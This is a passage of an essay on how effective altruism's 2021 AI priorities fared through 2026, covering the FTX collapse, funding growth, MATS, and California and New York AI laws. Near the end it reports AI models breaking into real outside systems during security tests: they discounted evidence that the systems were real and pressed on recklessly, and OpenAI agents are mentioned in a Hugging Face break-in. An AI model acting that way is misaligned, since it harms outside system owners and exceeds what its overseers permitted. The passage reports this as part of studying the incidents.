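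2. Nobody knew which intermediate goals would make a good outcome more likely. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced people, who did not even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk.
3. It was hard to design research projects that would clarify these goals and that people who weren't longtermists could carry out.

The bottlenecks reinforced each other. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have paid many more outsiders to pursue them, but finding those goals required longtermists, who were scarce. Hiring outsiders for governance work was easier than knowing what to hire them for, since most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants already supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism.

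Because the goals were still unclear, his career advice was for people to find out what they were good at, and to build skills and credibility over many years so that they could help later. They could also help other thoughtful longtermists do the same. He was thinking especially of a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions about AI. If it came before 2100, he guessed it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. The key actors would be technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other places, along with leading technology companies and perhaps some chipmakers.

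This advice is sensible if the critical period comes in 2045, but if it came in 2025, someone who started in 2021 would have had only four years to become credible.

Muehlhauser was more cautious about research into the goals themselves. He and several others had tried it, but it was unclear whether they had made much more progress. He suggested that people first study widely, talk to experienced people and work in a government or a top AI lab. Alternatively, they could answer a narrow question from someone who had already done those things.

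One commenter was surprised by this, because hardly anyone seemed to have tried. The commenter would have expected lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but had seen very little of these. The challenge is fair, because a few people failing to find a strategy doesn't show that the usual planning methods would fail too.

By October 2021, Open Philanthropy had granted $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The grant made up about 77% of the total for a batch of six recent grants. It was almost as much as Todd's estimate of what the movement spent on AI in 2019, although it presumably covered several years. Muehlhauser had praised the center's work on semiconductor supply chains as some of the most informative research for longtermists thinking about AI governance.

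## How the 2021 priorities fared from 2022 to 2026

In July 2022, nine months after London and four months before ChatGPT's release, CEA held an EA Global in San Francisco. This time, some of the recordings are about AI. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast EA Talks* lists 15 episodes from the conference, four of them on AI, judging by their titles.

Danny Hernandez compared betting on AI to betting on semiconductors in the 1970s. He discussed three trends behind AI progress: better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending. Their effects multiply, so if each one doubles, developers have eight times as much "effective compute" for training a model. Hernandez measured this growth in jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, extended the trends 10 to 20 years and considered what AI would probably be able to do by then. Todd's London talk included no such forecast.

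Two of the others were workshops. Neel Nanda's was for people who knew something about AI safety but often deferred to others. Participants each picked a concrete question about AI and practised forming their own view. In the other workshop, Ruby Bloom, who led the team at the forum LessWrong, asked participants to think through their plans for working on alignment and the steps needed to solve it. The fourth was a talk by Haydn Belfield, who called competition law one of the most important levers for AI governance. In Cambridge that February, he had suggested using it to prevent one company from becoming dominant.

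Four AI talks out of 15, against none out of ten, is weak evidence of a change in priorities. If the 25 recordings were divided at random into groups of 15 and ten, all four AI talks would land in the San Francisco group about 11% of the time. The podcast also carries only a selection of talks. It has three episodes from the London conference earlier in 2022, none about AI, and it lacks a London talk on presenting data that CEA's Nathan and Darnell (2023) picked as a highlight in *2022 EA conference talks are now live*. Location may matter as much as the date, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

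All four talks were out by the end of October 2022, which makes it a less likely explanation for London that CEA didn't want to publish talks on AI.

### What FTX took with it

Will MacAskill opened the 2022 London conference by encouraging ambition, as Todd had, though he also covered risks to the movement's culture. The movement's funding was close to its peak. Forbes put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022, which brought the total to nearly $50 billion, according to the forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*.

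FTX went bankrupt that November. US prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

In 80,000 Hours' July 2021 estimate, the FTX team accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46.1 billion, nearly all of it Bankman-Fried's own fortune. Without the FTX team's share, $29.6 billion remains, still about three times what Todd thought the movement had in 2015. The true figure in November 2022 was lower, because Moskovitz's shares had also fallen a lot since the estimate. It was hard to tell how much lower. Moskovitz remarked that month that Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's figure.

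Most of what disappeared was money that nobody had given yet. In July 2021 Todd wrote that the FTX founders were giving only millions a year, and that the price of their stake would probably crash if they tried to sell much of it. By September 2022 their foundation had given out $160 million. The forum post gives a rough guess that 50% to 80% of that went to longtermist causes, which would be $80 million to $128 million. That is a lot for those causes, given that the whole movement spent about $40 million on AI in 2019.

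The movement still had its largest funder after FTX collapsed. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put giving by Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations at about $700 million a year, well above Todd's estimate for the entire movement. Even this was modest for big philanthropy, since the Hewlett Foundation alone gave $529 million in 2021.

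The collapse arguably did more harm to Todd's case for ambition than to the budget, because his main example of what members could achieve by aiming high had become an example of the harm they could do. He had warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value, which would have left $3.3 billion, and had advised small donors to hold investments that didn't rise and fall with Facebook and cryptocurrency. But he was thinking about markets, not fraud.

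80,000 Hours (2023) revised its advice the following May. In its article on earning to give, it now presented Bankman-Fried as a negative example and was more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, though it did not rule it out. The charity toned down its language about maximising because staff thought it plausible that his willingness to maximise naively had contributed to FTX's collapse. It wrote more about character and about not doing things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards for the sake of a greater good. It also started vetting more thoroughly the people it featured.

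80,000 Hours kept Todd's slogan about limiting your downsides and then aiming high, but in a broader form. In London, limiting your downsides had mostly meant having a backup plan. 80,000 Hours now told readers to limit the downsides for the world as well. Todd had also called for founders, but 80,000 Hours took founding new projects off its list of priority paths, partly because there was less money and partly because so many people had recently started one.

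### From $40 million to $1 billion

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), did not sharply increase its funding for AI safety until more than two years later. It gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024. In 2025 it gave $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

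The chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that he had initially doubted whether work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He had half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it hadn't, and by March 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default. But he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would be creating organisations that could use more money later.

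Instead it roughly tripled. The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the 2019 figures are Todd's:

| Year | Whose money | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whole movement | $40 million | $41 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million |
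| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

(The AI figures from 2024 onwards cover technical safety, security and building up the field.)

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was moving quickly mainly because AI that transforms the world might arrive within a few years, and because new donors might soon appear and organisations needed time to grow before the money came. Other funders are expanding too. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million in 2025 and expects to give $350 million in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026.

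In 2021, AI had the largest dollar gap of any cause between the funding it received and the funding the movement's leaders wanted for it. The funding gap, at least, has since closed. The leaders had wanted 28% of all resources to go to AI, and in 2025 it received about a third of Coefficient Giving's budget.

This did not come at the expense of global health. In London, Todd had said he wouldn't cut funding for global poverty but hoped other causes would grow faster over the next ten years. AI did so within about five. Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $3.5 billion for the following two years.

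Coefficient Giving also directed more than $1 billion in 2025, passing the yearly amount that Todd thought Moskovitz and Tuna would need to reach. Over $200 million of it came from other donors. Funders who were holding money back in 2021 now have a reason to give sooner in global health as well. If many more donors arrive, they will fund the most cost-effective opportunities, so a dollar should save more lives today than it will then.

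Some projects have reached, or nearly reached, Todd's megaproject threshold of $100 million a year. The new money for GiveWell includes $2 billion for malaria over two years, or ten times that amount each year. Malaria programmes deliver physical products such as bed nets, which fits the objection that other kinds of charity rarely get that big.

The AI project closest to meeting Todd's definition is Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the DeepMind researchers at London 2021. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it, its largest AI safety grant. Resolution would have to spend this within about 19 months to meet the definition. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is receiving $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to budget more for computing power and salaries, so research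 groups can spend more without hiring in proportion.

### People, careers and conferences

Todd said alignment lacked a field to hire from. It now has one, partly because the movement paid to build it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a $250,000 grant to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

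Funders are also recruiting well beyond the movement. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after their first conversation.

There is still a shortage of people, though. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them and has started a programme to find founders, three years after 80,000 Hours played down founding as a career path. Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's own growth, so Todd's call for more grantmakers still looks right.

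80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, a subject Todd had barely touched on in London.

The conference has changed less visibly. EA Global: London 2025 took place from 6 to 8 June at a hotel beside the O2 arena. The Centre for Effective Altruism still mainly admitted people who had acted on the movement's ideas, but it sometimes admitted less committed people whose professional background could help other attendees, which presumably made room for AI specialists. The Centre was also cutting costs by providing fewer meals and less travel support.

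Luma's *Reflect & Connect*, an undated events page, advertises a morning in London for EA Global attendees working in AI safety. The event was full, with 55 people going, which is a small sign of demand for AI safety events.

### Depending on AI companies

Todd thought in July 2021 that another donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna would probably appear within a few years. Several may now be emerging at Anthropic. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* reports that over 60 past and present employees have pledged a tenth of their income to charity.

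*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares are worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, more than everything Todd counted in 2021, but they are not effective altruism's money. One use Anthropic has suggested is dealing with AI's effects on jobs.

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that, as a result, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. For example, Redwood Research helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is planning for this new wealth.

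In 2021 the movement's funding depended on Facebook and FTX. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years, the same fall Todd had imagined for FTX. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low". Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is now heavily tied to AI as well.

Another commenter suggested that a crash might be fine, because money for AI safety would matter less if AI had stalled. But this argument only works if the crash happens because AI has stalled. FTX's failure did not slow AI down, so it did not reduce the need for safety funding. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case the money would disappear but the risk would remain.

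### Laws and break-ins

In 2021 Muehlhauser could not say which intermediate goals AI governance should pursue. People in the field now at least have laws to work on. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

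These laws create work that lawyers and engineers can do without being longtermists, such as checking whether a framework is any good. They don't settle Muehlhauser's harder questions, including whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

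Muehlhauser had advised people to build credibility, especially in government, but ties to effective altruism may now make this harder in Washington. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement. A former Trump White House official also publicised a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's.

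Alignment researchers can now study real incidents as well as toy cases like CoinRun. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

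These cases support only part of the argument Shah set out in 2021. The models hid nothing, and they were doing a task people had given them. But they kept going despite signs that they should stop, which should slightly weaken Shah's doubt that a trained system would pursue a goal relentlessly.
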